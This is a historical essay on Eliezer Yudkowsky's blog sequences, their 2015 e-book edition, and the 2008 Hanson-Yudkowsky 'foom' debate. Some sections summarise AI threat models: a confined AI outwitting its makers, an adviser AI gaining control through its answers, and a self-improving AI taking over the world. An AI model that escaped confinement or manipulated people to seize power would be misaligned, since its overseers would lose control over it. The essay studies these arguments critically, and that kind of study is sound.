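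Yudkowsky never published the short popular book he had planned, although he was still working on one in 2011. The institute, by then called MIRI, instead released a collection of the blog posts as an e-book on 12 March 2015. It timed the release to coincide with the end of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's long and popular fan fiction, because it hoped to reach the story's readers. Buyers could choose their own price, including nothing, or pay $4.99 on Amazon.

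The title was *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*. In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary being physically identical to a person but without consciousness, and Yudkowsky had written several essays against the idea. In *Announcement*, Bensinger (2015) said the odd title should warn off people expecting a self-help book or an academic text, and attract readers who like strange intellectual subjects.

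The collection contains 333 of the blog essays and five older pieces from Yudkowsky's website, with a preface by him and six introductions by Bensinger. It runs to about 600,000 words, or 1,800 pages. The essays form 26 sequences, lettered A to Z, in six books. The subjects below follow the descriptions on LessWrong.

| Book | Sequences | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Map and Territory | 4 | Belief, evidence and explanation |
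| How to Actually Change Your Mind | 7 | Self-deception and motivated reasoning |
| The Machine in the Ghost | 3 | Evolution, minds and concepts |
| Mere Reality | 6 | Physics, consciousness and the role of science |
| Mere Goodness | 3 | Values and ethics |
| Becoming Stronger | 3 | Yudkowsky's past mistakes, self-improvement and groups |

Bensinger added 58 essays that had never belonged to a named sequence and removed 105 that had. These figures imply that the named sequences had held about 380 essays, which agrees with the wiki's estimate that they covered around half of the total. The book therefore contains fewer than half of the 702 posts in the rerun.

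Bensinger mostly cut the more speculative material. He heavily shortened and reordered the series on quantum physics, in which Yudkowsky argues for the many-worlds interpretation, and the series on metaethics, which is about what moral statements mean. He dropped most of "Fun Theory", 26 essays on what would make life in a very advanced future worth living, and most of "Ethical Injunctions", on following moral rules even when breaking them seems justified. He merged and expanded the two introductory sequences to emphasize cognitive biases more. Most of the wording stayed the same.

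His main aim was to give the essays an order. He wrote on LessWrong that the old sequences, despite their name, had looked more like a looping web than a line, and that readers had often complained that there was no standard order. The new arrangement could be read from beginning to end. The institute later printed the first two books separately.

### What Yudkowsky thought he had done wrong

In the preface, dated February 2015, Yudkowsky lists five large mistakes. The worst, he thinks, was treating rationality as a theory to explain, when the main difficulty was learning to practise it. He also wrote to help people solve big, important problems and chose impressive, abstract examples, although skills are easier to practise on things close at hand. He writes that the essays had too much about rational belief and too little about rational action, and that he organised them badly and should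 have created a wiki much earlier.

Yudkowsky had seen the problem of practice in his first post, which compared rationality to a martial art, but he then wrote several hundred essays with few exercises in them, an omission he later admitted. By 2015 he was leaving it to the Center for Applied Rationality, a separate nonprofit that taught workshops, to fill the gap.

His remaining regret was about his tone. He had tried to discuss ideas before calling them stupid, but he had still called many ideas stupid. In 2009 he thought open contempt for something like homeopathy might jolt people out of believing in it. Six years later he still thought this contempt had helped some readers, but he worried more about building communities in which people routinely mock unpopular views.

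Yudkowsky nevertheless believed that the essays had helped a surprising number of people and were "better than nothing". The evidence for this is mostly testimony from readers who liked them. One comment on the 2007 announcement gives a specific example. The commenter had thought he understood gravity because he knew that it was the curvature of space-time. After reading Yudkowsky, he realised that the phrase didn't let him predict anything, and he bought textbooks on general relativity and quantum physics to learn the mathematics. The essays changed his behaviour, though in the kind of abstract subject that Yudkowsky later regretted dwelling on.

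### Readers' complaints

The obvious complaint was length. When a reader asked for an abridged version of about 300 pages, Bensinger replied that cutting it that much would mean rewriting a lot of the material, and that an entirely new handbook might then be more useful. He hoped the first book, printed separately, would serve as a short introduction.

The most detailed criticism came from a commenter on LessWrong's release post who had considered buying the collection for other people but soon decided it would probably do nothing for them. The commenter pointed out that an essay about 15% of the way through uses "probability distributions" without explanation, and that many links lead to chapters a newcomer hasn't reached. The commenter also objected that the early essays repeatedly use religion as an example of false belief, which would offend a religious family before the book had taught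 them about defensive reactions. Another commenter found it ironic that Yudkowsky apologizes for abstract examples just before an introduction about drawing balls from an urn.

Bensinger accepted much of this. He asked for better opening examples, and promised a glossary in future editions and footnotes for some of the technical asides. He would not remove the attacks on religion, because they are so pervasive in the essays that he would have had to create a new book. A different reader complained that the editing had gone too far and had replaced vivid examples with weak ones. The two complaints conflict, and an editor who kept Yudkowsky's wording could not have satisfied both.

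The sharpest dispute was about scholarship. Luke Muehlhauser, who was running the institute at the time, wrote *Eliezer's Sequences and Mainstream Academia* (2012) to connect the essays to earlier academic work. Yudkowsky cited little and preferred to work out much of philosophy for himself. Muehlhauser feared that readers would therefore think the ideas more original than they were, or more eccentric, and would struggle to find the relevant literature. He listed examples:

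- Any good textbook on evolutionary biology covers most of what the essays say about evolution.
- The essays on bias draw on the tradition of Daniel Kahneman, the psychologist who did much of the founding research.
- The conclusion about free will is standard compatibilism, the view that people can choose freely even if earlier causes determine everything they do.
- The theory of metaethics resembles those of the philosophers Frank Jackson and Peter Railton, and has to answer some of the same objections.

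Yudkowsky objected strongly in the comments. He said that he had credited the standard science he reported, and that Muehlhauser was overstating the overlap in philosophy. Two people can reach similar conclusions by different arguments, and he thought the arguments were most of the substance. He also complained that one reader had already announced on Twitter that the Sequences were mostly not original. Muehlhauser pointed to the qualifications in his text and added a note that most of the Sequences' content was probably original, but he stood by his claim that people often credited Yudkowsky with other people's ideas.

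A commenter on Muehlhauser's post thought the real problem, which both men had missed, was the essays' confidence. Compatibilism has only a slim majority among philosophers who specialise in the question, yet LessWrong's users treated it as settled by a few blog posts that never went beyond undergraduate level or answered the usual objections. Better citations would have met Muehlhauser's concern without answering those objections. Another user replied that the answer really was obvious, and that philosophers who make a career of a debate may not want it to end. This reply is weak because it would excuse anyone from reading the specialists on any subject.

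Whether the essays were original also mattered to the institute. Another participant observed that potential donors used them to judge Yudkowsky's talent as a thinker, and so to guess the institute's chances of success.

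## Essays on evolution that led to a point about AI, late 2007

In November 2007, three months after he began posting daily, Yudkowsky wrote thirty posts for Overcoming Bias, most of them about evolution, motives and wishes. They led to *Fake Utility Functions*, an essay dated 6 December, in which he argued that no simple formula captures what people value, and that a superintelligent AI pursuing such a formula could therefore cause a catastrophe.

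A utility function is a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. An agent with such a function chooses the action *a* that has the highest expected utility:

EU(a) = Σ P(o|a) × U(o)

The sum runs over all outcomes *o*. P(o|a) is the probability of outcome *o* if the agent takes action *a*, and U(o) is the utility of that outcome. Yudkowsky often met people who thought they had found a very simple utility function that would make any superintelligence safe, and he planned to answer them at the start of November.

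He explained the delay in *Fake Fake Utility Functions*, which appeared the day before the essay. Each time he tried to write the essay, he found that readers would need something else first. He listed 31 of these preliminary essays and gave reasons for them. The text mentions "Less Wrong posts", though it dates from more than a year before LessWrong opened, so someone has edited it since. But GreaterWrong (2007), an alternative interface to LessWrong's archive, lists 25 of the 31 under November, with dates that fit his account. Its timestamps run several hours ahead of California time, so an essay dated 2 November may have appeared on the evening of 1 November in California.

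### Evolution without foresight

Yudkowsky wanted an example of people misjudging what a simple goal implies, and the best real example he knew came from biology. After a few hours, he had written only an introduction to evolution. He posted part of it separately as *An Alien God*, dated 2 November.

Yudkowsky explains that a gene becomes common when its effects cause more copies of it to reach the next generation. Nobody looks ahead or decides what would be a good idea. In the human eye, the nerves lie in front of the light-sensitive cells, which creates a blind spot. An engineer could redesign the whole eye at once, but a mutation that reversed only the light-sensitive cells would blind the animal. Kindness has no influence either, because, he writes, "There's no one to argue with." Old elephants starve when their last teeth fall out. A painless death would neither help nor hinder the spread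 of their genes, since they won't breed again, so it doesn't evolve.

The essay presented evolution as a process that produces intricate designs without a mind. It also described a mistake that recurs throughout the series. Amateur biologists think of an improvement they would like to see, then look for reasons why it would help the animal reproduce, much as the clever arguer in Yudkowsky's September essay writes his conclusion before his arguments.

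*The Tragedy of Group Selectionism*, dated 7 November, showed professionals doing the same. Vero Wynne-Edwards and other biologists had believed that predators would limit their own breeding to avoid exhausting their prey. *On The False Allure of Group Selection* (Tooby, 2023) says Wynne-Edwards claimed that animals sacrifice their own reproduction to keep the local group within the environment's capacity.

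A simple calculation shows the difficulty. Suppose that half the foxes in a region carry a gene for restraint and leave two surviving cubs each, while the others leave three. After *n* generations the restrained foxes' share of the population is

2ⁿ / (2ⁿ + 3ⁿ)

The restrained foxes' share of the population is 40% after one generation and less than 2% after ten. The unrestrained foxes may eventually run out of rabbits, but by then hardly any restrained ones are left to benefit.

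Yudkowsky also described an experiment in which the biologist Michael Wade selected groups of beetles for small populations. According to Yudkowsky, the adults ate eggs and larvae, especially female larvae, instead of breeding less. A later reader checked the paper and did not find that detail, so it is doubtful. The argument doesn't depend on it, because eating a rival's young also keeps the population small, without reducing the eater's own number of descendants.

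In the comments on Overcoming Bias, Barkley Rosser, who edited a journal that covered evolutionary economics, objected that selection between groups can work under the right conditions. Yudkowsky replied that he had mentioned the modern revival of group selection theory. That December, according to Scientific American, the biologists E. O. Wilson and David Sloan Wilson published guidelines for applying the revived theory. Yudkowsky's argument about AI depended only on the historical example. Rosser agreed that Wynne-Edwards had not known the conditions under which group selection works, and that Wynne-Edwards's critic George Williams had been right in 1966.

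### One criterion and many desires

"Fake Selfishness", "Fake Morality" and "Fake Optimization Criteria", published between 8 and 10 November, extended the point from biologists to anyone who claims to follow a single principle. Someone who says only selfishness matters, but defends selfishness by describing how it benefits society, evidently cares about society too.

The next four essays explained where people's actual motives come from. The last, *Thou Art Godshatter* (13 November), begins with a puzzle. Natural selection favours only inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly success in passing on one's genes through offspring or other relatives. Yet nobody had an explicit concept of it before the twentieth century, and people happily use contraception.

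Yudkowsky's explanation is that rewards evolved long before planning did. An animal can't work out that sugar eaten in autumn becomes fat that keeps it alive to breed in spring. But animals that enjoyed sugar left more descendants, so the enjoyment spread. When human ancestors became able to plan, they planned how to get the rewards they already wanted. People therefore have what he calls "a thousand shards of desire", including desires for food, sex, status, play and learning, which they pursue whether or not doing so leads to children.

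*Thou Art Godshatter* supplied the main factual premise of the December essay *Fake Utility Functions*, that human values are numerous and do not all derive from one master value. It also contains a point that the December essay does not use, though it bears on AI at least as directly. Natural selection applied one criterion for millions of years and produced minds that don't care about that criterion, so a designer's goal need not carry over to the thing designed.

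"Terminal Values and Instrumental Values", dated 15 November, distinguished what people want for its own sake from what they want as a means to something else. "Evolving to Extinction" and "No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices", dated 16 and 17 November, then addressed readers who might still propose genetic fitness as the one true goal. Fitness can even harm a species. Commenters on the group-selection essay had discussed an example, a mouse gene that males with one copy pass to about 90% of their sperm, instead of the usual half, although offspring with two copies die.

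### Wishes, lost purposes and enthusiasm

"Artificial Addition" and "Truly Part Of You", dated 20 and 21 November, are about copying a process's results without copying the process. Unlike a machine that can add, one with a memorised list of sums needs a new entry for every question not already on the list.

*The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, dated 24 November, applied this idea to goals. Yudkowsky imagines an Outcome Pump, a device that resets the universe repeatedly until a chosen outcome occurs. Your mother is trapped in a burning building, and you set the pump to get her far away from it. The gas main explodes and hurls her body clear. You could add that she must be alive, then that she must be uninjured, but each condition still allows other disasters. A human rescuer needs no such list because the rescuer already knows, and mostly shares, the wishes behind the request. Yudkowsky concludes,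 "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

If human desires are many and separate, a short instruction to a powerful device will leave most of them out, and the device has no reason to respect the omitted ones. quinesie, who discovered LessWrong years later, read the pump as an analogy for an AI that naively maximises whatever people say they want. Yudkowsky has since added a note above the essay saying that its point is how complex human values are, which matters for what an AI would have to *want*. An AI could understand those values perfectly and still pursue something else. In the note, he protests that people misrepresent the essay as a claim that superintelligences would find human values hard to understand or predict.

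"Lost Purposes", dated 25 November, extended the warning to people's own goals. Someone driving to a shop for milk should turn round on learning there is milk at home, but will carry on if they remember only "drive to the shop". Similarly, a designer who keeps a simple goal but forgets why it seemed good can't notice when it stops serving its purpose.

The last group of essays, from 27 November to early December, explained why clever people become attached to simple formulas. They began with the affect heuristic, the tendency to judge a thing's particular merits by one's general feeling about it. In the similar halo effect, one attractive quality makes a person's other qualities look better. Yudkowsky combined the two in what he called an affective death spiral. An exciting idea seems to explain something, which makes it more exciting, which makes the next claim for it easier to believe.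 A believer's enthusiasm is therefore very weak evidence for a formula, though the essays don't show that any formula is false.

### The argument and its gaps

In *Fake Utility Functions*, Yudkowsky brought these ideas together. His main example is someone who proposes that a superintelligence should maximise complexity. Asked about a mother's love for her children, this person replies that the relationship is complex, so the AI will encourage it. But an AI that really maximised complexity would look for something more complex than the family and, if it found it, replace the family. The proposer started from parental love and reasoned backwards to the formula, much as Wynne-Edwards started from well-behaved predators.

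Yudkowsky adds that leaving out even one value could be disastrous. He illustrates this with Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands", a story about robots that look after people so thoroughly that nobody is allowed to run their own life. A story can show that such an outcome is conceivable, but not how likely it is.

Yudkowsky also compares reducing morality to a simple function with compressing a large computer file to 10 bits. Ten bits can distinguish only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 files, so almost no large file can be compressed that far. Some large files do have short descriptions; for example, a short program can print a million digits of π. The length of the shortest program that produces a piece of data is its Kolmogorov complexity, and he claims that human values have high Kolmogorov complexity. This is likely, because natural selection added human desires piecemeal, but there could still be a shorter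 description that nobody has found.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, made a more basic objection in the comments. He said that utilitarians who think happiness is the only good for people know that people want other things. Their theory is about what makes a life go well, so a list of what people want can't refute it. Yudkowsky replied that he would refuse to have his brain rewired to enjoy an illusion of scientific discovery, and that he considered this an important moral decision. He asked why he should listen to someone who told him that happiness was all that was good for him. Ord called the score "nil all", since each of them had so far offered only an intuition.

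Ord was right that facts about the origin of desires don't settle what is good. But he also wrote that he would have strong reservations about making happiness an AI's goal, given his uncertainty and the harm a mistake could do. On this practical question, he and Yudkowsky were close. Whichever of them is right about utilitarianism, anyone who wants an AI to protect what people care about has good reason to distrust a one-line goal.

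A bad formula leads to disaster only if the AI is powerful enough to get its way and pursues the formula without accepting correction. The November essays hardly argue for either condition. One commenter asked why the AI couldn't work like a subordinate, who can ask the boss when unsure what the boss wants. Another, Roland, suggested first building an obedient AI that only answered questions. Stuart Armstrong replied that a clever enough adviser could gain control through its answers, for instance by persuading people to adopt an economy that only it could run.

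Yudkowsky told a reader that spoken instructions would hardly make a powerful AI safe if it didn't already know what people wanted, but he put off most of the discussion. An addendum limits the essay's scope to why simple functions fail to capture human values. In the comments he allowed that his arguments up to then didn't rule out a complex utility function working. The essays therefore give good grounds for rejecting AI designs that use a simple function to represent human values, but leave open how dangerous AI would be and whether an AI could learn its goals from people.

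### What readers could have known

In October 2007 no reader could have foreseen the route Yudkowsky's essays would take to the point about AI, because he hadn't planned it. By his own account, he still expected to publish the AI essay straight after "Fake Justification", which appeared on 31 October, California time. It was easier to guess that he would write about AI. He worked openly for an institute devoted to AI, had spoken at its summit in September, and in October had presented Pascal's Mugging partly as a problem for AI designers. Readers who knew only his posts on evidence and self-deception had fewer clues.

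The first evolution essays gave little sign that they would lead to a point about AI. Neither *An Alien God* nor *Thou Art Godshatter* mentions AI, although the second uses a lot of programmers' language, describing people as "protein computers" and saying that evolution can't rewrite its code quickly. Commenters on *An Alien God* discussed rattlesnakes, watchmakers and whether a toaster's thermostat works against its heating coils. The blog Liberty Corner, in *Evolution as God?* (2007), treated the essay as an attack on religion and told Yudkowsky not to cloak his disbelief "in the language of science". That was a reasonable reading of what he had written by 2 November.

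Five days later, one of the first commenters on the group-selection essay asked whether Yudkowsky had now prepared his audience for a discussion of AI, or of "optimizing processes". In the same thread Yudkowsky wrote that he had "a unique professional perspective" on how tragic this kind of thinking was likely to be. He mentioned AI explicitly in the essays of 20 and 21 November. "Artificial Addition" draws lessons from the history of AI, and "Truly Part Of You" opens with a criticism of AI programs whose symbols had meaningful names but no understanding behind them. AI still served as an example of confused thinking in these essays, and a reader could have missed that the essays on evolution and wishes were leading to a claim about how to build AI.

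### Teaching or leading

*Fake Fake Utility Functions* supports the view that this was ordinary teaching. In it, Yudkowsky describes an essay that kept growing, and jokes that he had fallen for the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a task will take. Explaining evolution before using it in an argument isn't hiding anything. Most of the steps are also useful by themselves, and a reader can accept the account of group selection while rejecting everything about AI.

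The less friendly reading is that Yudkowsky got readers to agree to each premise before they knew what it was for. *Fake Fake Utility Functions* openly shows that he reached his conclusion first and then chose the material that led to it. It also gives a purpose that *An Alien God* had not stated, which was that learning about evolution would "shake people loose of their human assumptions" when they imagined other nonhuman processes. By the standard of his own September essays, readers should allow for how an arguer has selected the evidence, which is hard to do if they don't know what he is arguing for.

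When a commenter asked for a hint of where the essays were going, Yudkowsky denied that he would "spring some grand, predefined conclusion" on anyone. He wrote that he was gradually springing only an understanding of the Friendly AI problem and its difficulty. In his experience, the main obstacle in such discussions was getting people to understand the question. He was answering as a teacher would, but he conceded part of the complaint by using the word "spring" and by suggesting that people must accept a month of preparation before they can see that a problem is hard.

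The evidence suggests that the essays were meant to teach, though Yudkowsky disclosed their purpose late. Not knowing that they led to a point about AI may have helped some readers judge the biology fairly, since they had no side to defend. When he stated the conclusion, he listed the supporting essays, which made them easy to check. He did not explain his motives for the whole blogging project until February 2009.

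His handling of the discussion afterwards is harder to defend. He told commenters in capitals that they were not ready for general issues of Friendly AI, and cited the psychologist Norman Maier's rule that a group should discuss a problem thoroughly before proposing solutions. A commenter called Roko protested that he did not see how to work on the problem without proposing preliminary answers. Armstrong gave out his email address so that people could continue elsewhere. The rule may be good advice for a meeting, but here he had chosen the premises himself and was also deciding which objections had to wait.

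Some readers missed the old subject. One commented on *Fake Fake Utility Functions* that the month had been interesting, but that the blog had perhaps been more enjoyable when it was just about overcoming bias, and suggested that Yudkowsky should have his own blog.

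## AI moves to the front of the blog, 2008 to January 2009

Yudkowsky went back to human reasoning at the start of 2008. In January he wrote about party politics, probability and the inconsistent ways people choose between gambles, and in February he began a long series on words. One of his points, as LessWrong summarises it, was that calling something by a word can hide a guess about it. In one example, the last eleven egg-shaped objects out of a barrel were blue, and people call blue egg-shaped objects "bleggs". Someone who reaches in, feels an egg shape and thinks "blegg" has predicted the object's colour without noticing. The series was about human thinking, but in August he used the same idea to argue against a proposal for making AI safe. By December, AI was the main subject of more than a third of his posts.

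### Quantum physics, possible minds and morality

From April to June, Yudkowsky wrote mostly about quantum mechanics. The theory's equations describe a particle as being in several states at once, but an observer finds it in only one. He argued for the many-worlds interpretation, in which every outcome happens, but in separate branches that no longer affect each other. He preferred it because it needs no extra law to make the other outcomes disappear. He thought physicists had not settled on it decades earlier because scientists customarily wait for a decisive experiment, while a good Bayesian would already favour the simpler theory. Physicists still disagree about the interpretation, so it is a risky example of a question settled by careful reasoning.

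The connection with AI was the claim that a good enough reasoner needs surprisingly little evidence. In his May essay "That Alien Message", Yudkowsky imagined a world of unusually clever people who receive pictures from outside their universe, years apart. They work out the senders' physics and eventually gain power over the senders, who think far more slowly and suspect nothing. The clever people stand for an AI confined to a computer by its makers. The story makes it easier to see why confinement might fail, but it assumes an enormous advantage in speed and intelligence and gives no reason to expect one. Around the end of May he published "A Premature Word on AI", whose title suggests that he still thought his readers needed more preparation.

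In the summer of 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in "The Design Space of Minds-In-General" that human minds occupy a tiny part of the range of possible minds, so people should distrust any claim about what all AIs would do. In "No Universally Compelling Arguments", he added that no argument can persuade every possible mind, because whether an argument persuades a mind depends on how that mind is built. An AI designer therefore can't count on a machine becoming kind once it is clever enough to understand the case for kindness.

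This raised the question of whether morality was merely a matter of taste, and Yudkowsky spent much of July and August arguing that it wasn't. He held that "right" refers to a particular, very complicated standard that humans have, and that it would keep that meaning even if people took a pill that made them enjoy murder. "Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps" is a parable about creatures who care only that the number of pebbles in a heap is prime, although they have never stated the rule. Some of them assume that any sufficiently intelligent machine will build correct heaps too. Readers can see that it won't, and Yudkowsky wanted them to recognise the same mistake in their own hopes that an intelligent AI would follow human morality.

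Yudkowsky applied the lesson about words in "Magical Categories", from August. Bill Hibbard, who had answered his draft chapters in 2006, had proposed building machines that learn to recognise happiness in human faces and voices, and whose goal is to make people happy. Yudkowsky objected that a machine trained on pictures of smiles might learn a different category from the one its programmers had in mind, and fill the galaxy with tiny smiling faces. He also told the story, probably a legend, of a neural network that was supposed to detect camouflaged tanks but had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. The objection works against training on a narrow set of examples, but is weaker against a system that keeps learning from correction, a possibility his commenters had raised in December 2007.

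### An account of his own errors

In September and early October, Yudkowsky explained how he had come to hold these views. The LessWrong Wiki lists fourteen essays under the heading "Yudkowsky's Coming of Age". As a teenager he had valued intelligence above almost everything else. He had reasoned that if anything was truly right, a superintelligence would discover it and act on it, so the best thing anyone could do was build one as soon as possible. He had planned to build one himself.

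Yudkowsky's doubts began when he conceded that he might be wrong about morality and looked for an AI design that would still be safe if he was. For some time he treated this as a precaution and kept his old theory. Later he came to see intelligence as a physical process that steers the world towards some outcomes over others, whatever those outcomes are. In "The Magnitude of His Own Folly", he wrote that he could have destroyed the world if he had been able to carry out his early plans.

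These essays were more openly about AI than anything he had written in 2007, but they also fit the blog's official subject, because he used himself as an example of how a clever person could defend a mistake for years. He wrote them long after the events they describe, and by then he wanted readers to take the danger seriously, so they are better evidence of what he believed in 2008 than of how he had changed his mind.

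At the end of October he tried to say what intelligence was without referring to people. "Measuring Optimization Power" ranks all possible outcomes by how much an agent prefers them and asks how small a target the agent has hit. In symbols, the power in bits is

−log₂(outcomes at least as good as the actual one / all possible outcomes)

An agent that achieves one of the best 1,024 outcomes out of 1,048,576 has hit a target of one in 1,024, which is 10 bits of optimization. The measure depends on how one counts the possible outcomes, and there is no obvious way to count them for anything as complicated as the world. But it let Yudkowsky discuss natural selection, engineers and AI in the same terms, which he needed to do for his next subject.

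A newcomer could still take Overcoming Bias for a blog about bias. On 19 October, nameandnature told friends that its purpose was "self-help and social change" and explained what a cognitive bias was.

### The debate with Hanson

Hanson and Yudkowsky had already exchanged posts about the Singularity in June, and some readers wanted more. When Hanson talked about quitting regular blogging and asked for requests, one reader who had found the earlier posts highly entertaining voted for "one last post on why Eliezer's view of the Singularity is nonsense". LessWrong Wiki's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* calls the exchange that followed "long-awaited". "Foom" was their word for an AI's sudden growth in ability.

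Hanson opened the debate on 12 November, and the main argument lasted about a month. The institute later published it as a book, Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Excluding the postscript, the book contains 27 posts by Hanson, 25 by Yudkowsky and three by guests. One of Hanson's posts and one of Yudkowsky's date from June. Yudkowsky posted 23 of his in the 24 days from 18 November to 11 December, according to the dates on GreaterWrong.

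Hanson and Yudkowsky both expected AI to bring drastic change. Hanson thought machine intelligence would most likely come from brain emulation, which means running a scanned brain as a program. Since firms could copy these emulated workers cheaply, he expected the world economy to double in weeks or months instead of about fifteen years. They disagreed about who would gain. Hanson expected the gains to be spread across many firms and projects, while Yudkowsky thought one AI might improve itself fast enough to far surpass everyone else.

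Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, which planned to develop tools that helped improve each other, keep the improvements to itself, and continue until it could "take over the world". He asked readers what would convince them that the plan had even a tiny chance of working. Tools often help improve other tools, he wrote, but these bursts of improvement usually run out quickly, and no more than three in history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

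Hanson's test case was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart saw that computers could help people build better computer tools, and he led a skilled team that tried to do it. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and never came close to displacing anyone. Hanson argued that this was because useful tools require thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. He asked why, if AI was like this, one small team or one machine should get so far ahead.

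He then listed conditions that affect how far a leader gets ahead of its competitors. A leader gains more when quality depends on a few crucial choices, and less when information leaks, competitors share standards or firms need supplies from each other. He thought information had leaked more during the spread of farming and industry than in earlier transitions, and wrote that this "seems to bode well for our future". In later posts he expected similar sharing among AI projects, which would buy and copy each other's knowledge and components.

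Hanson called this list "Friendliness Factors", and Yudkowsky protested in the comments that the title was needlessly confusing. Yudkowsky used "Friendly" to describe an AI's goals, so a machine more powerful than all its rivals could still be perfectly friendly. Although the two had shared a blog for two years, he wondered whether Hanson had "very little familiarity with my positions at all". Hanson apologised and changed a sentence.

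Yudkowsky accepted the factors on the list and added the one he considered most important, recursivity, which is the speed at which a competitor's output becomes part of the competitor itself. Engelbart's team made better tools, but the people using them still had the same brains, whereas an AI that rewrote its own program would improve the system making the improvements. He also pointed to human evolution, in which fairly modest changes to an ape's brain had led to cities and spacecraft in a very short time by evolutionary standards.

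He compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction. In a simple version, each improvement leads to *k* further improvements of the same size. The total after many rounds is

1 + k + k² + k³ + …

If *k* is 0.9, the total approaches 10 and the process dies out. If *k* is 1.1, the fiftieth round alone brings more than 100 times as much as the first, and the total grows without limit. The steady progress people are used to requires a value close to 1. Yudkowsky thought it would be a strange coincidence if a self-improving AI had such a value, so he expected it either to stall or to explode.

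This is a good reason not to assume that AI will progress at a human pace, but it doesn't show that *k* will exceed 1 or stay above it. Improvements may get harder to find as the easy ones run out. An AI may also have to wait for experiments, factories and money, which won't necessarily come sooner because the program runs faster. A high *k* also doesn't determine who benefits. If the improvements leak, the whole economy could grow explosively together, which was close to what Hanson expected.

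Much of the argument was therefore about what counts as evidence. Hanson wanted to reason from ideas, such as theories of growth and innovation, that economists had tested on familiar cases. Yudkowsky replied that those theories took human brains as given and might fail once brains changed. He preferred to study the causes directly and accept that he could give no exact dates or rates. Hanson answered that new abstractions nobody had tested on ordinary cases were a poor guide to extraordinary ones.

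In "What Core Argument?", Hanson guessed that for one AI to go from unimportant to able to take over the world in about a week, as in Yudkowsky's scenario, its capability would have to grow by more than 20 orders of magnitude. That is some 60 doublings, or about one every three hours. He thought that hardly any specialist in AI or economic growth would find this plausible, and that Yudkowsky's argument wasn't strong enough to outweigh their doubts. However, the week was the most extreme part of the scenario, and a single project could win with a slower takeoff if its rivals were even slower.

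In "Total Tech Wars", Hanson also warned that people who expect the winner of a technological race to take everything have a reason to treat every rival as an enemy. Yudkowsky didn't want a fight, but he could not give up the winner-take-all premise, because the whole case for building Friendly AI before anyone else built AI depended on it.

### The guests and the audience

Carl Shulman and James Miller wrote the guest posts. Shulman argued that even brain emulation, Hanson's own scenario, could produce a sudden winner. The first project to succeed could make many copies of its best researchers, have them improve the software in private, and get far ahead of its rivals. In a second post, he asked why huge numbers of emulated workers living at subsistence level would submit to "eviction" from their rented computers instead of seizing the property of rich humans.

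Miller, an economist at Smith College, thought somebody would probably pay for the first emulation for fame, long before it made commercial sense, so everyone would know years in advance that cheap ones were coming. Shulman had used Hanson's technology, emulation, to reach a conclusion closer to Yudkowsky's, while Miller expected a slower transition and said little about which project would win.

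The book reprints the authors' comments but leaves out most comments by readers. The comment totals on GreaterWrong give a rough idea of how much readers responded. Yudkowsky's debate posts have a median of 27 comments, compared with 67 for the ten essays he published that December on what makes life worth living. These totals include comments from later years, and readers of the debate could also reply to Hanson's posts, so the gap may overstate the difference in interest.

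Readers commented most on the least demanding posts. "What I Think, If Not Why", a plain list of Yudkowsky's opinions, has 103 comments. "Is That Your True Rejection?", which is mainly about people whose stated reason for disagreeing isn't their real one, has 100. "Hard Takeoff", where he set out his central prediction, has 34.

Later readers disagreed about the debate's value. In *poll aifoom debate in sequence reruns*, LessWrong users discussed whether to include it when they reposted the old essays. One proposed leaving out the debate itself and keeping only the posts about rationality. Another thought Hanson trusted empirical data too much and analytical arguments too little, and complained that Yudkowsky had repeated himself. A third remembered Yudkowsky as stuck explaining how to reason when he should have been presenting conclusions.

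Hanson and Yudkowsky did not settle the matter. According to the LessWrong Wiki, they argued in person in June 2011 at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm, and Hanson returned to the subject in 2014 with a post called "I Still Don't Get Foom". In 2017 they disagreed about whether AlphaGo Zero, a program that had taught itself the board game Go, was evidence for either side. Yudkowsky has since acknowledged that AI based on deep learning became capable faster and earlier than the view he had defended against Hanson implied.

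### A good future and a fragile one

On 15 December, in "Not Taking Over the World", Yudkowsky asked what anyone should do with the power a superintelligence would bring. Two days later he began a series called Fun Theory. Its last essay, "31 Laws of Fun", came out on 26 January 2009, according to riceissa, in *Eliezer Yudkowsky's non-sequence posts on LessWrong*. He argued that in a good future people would need real challenges, new things to learn, friends whose lives they affect, and the chance to achieve things by their own efforts, as well as comfort and pleasure.

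An AI that protected people had to know what was worth protecting, and it could also spoil their lives by doing everything for them. In "Amputation of Destiny", Yudkowsky complained about Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, in which benevolent machines run a rich and peaceful civilisation and leave its human citizens little of importance to do. Three essays from late December dealt with a more technical danger, that an AI predicting people by simulating them in great detail might create conscious beings inside its own program and then delete them. Yudkowsky wanted a test that would reliably rule this out, and he wanted the first powerful AI not to be a person itself.

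"Value is Fragile" followed on 29 January, bringing together Yudkowsky's essays on evolution, minds, morality and fun. He claimed that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless something with detailed human values shapes it. He had already argued in December 2007 that leaving out even one value could be disastrous, and his best example now was boredom. A mind with every human value except the wish for variety might find the single best experience and repeat it for ever. The missing value would be like one wrong digit in a telephone number, which makes the other digits useless.

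Like the essays of 2007, the example assumes an AI that nobody can stop or correct. It is less convincing for a world like the one Hanson expected, where many people and machines hold different, imperfect values and have to bargain with each other. The fragility of value therefore depends partly on the question the two men had failed to settle in December.

### Measuring the shift

GreaterWrong lists 31 posts by Yudkowsky for October 2007, just before the essays on evolution, and 34 for December 2008, which included the height of the debate. LessWrong Wiki's list of blog posts omits one of the October posts, an essay on immortality, which leaves 30 for that month.

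A post counts here as mainly about AI or the Singularity if its main subject is how artificial minds might work, how fast they might improve, or what they or their makers should do with their power. A post that only uses AI as an example doesn't count. The total includes notices and collections of quotations. The broader count adds every other post that the LessWrong Wiki places in the debate or in Fun Theory.

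| | October 2007 | December 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| All posts by Yudkowsky | 30 | 34 |
| Mainly about AI or the Singularity | 0 (0%) | 13 (38%) |
| Broader count | 0 (0%) | 26 (76%) |

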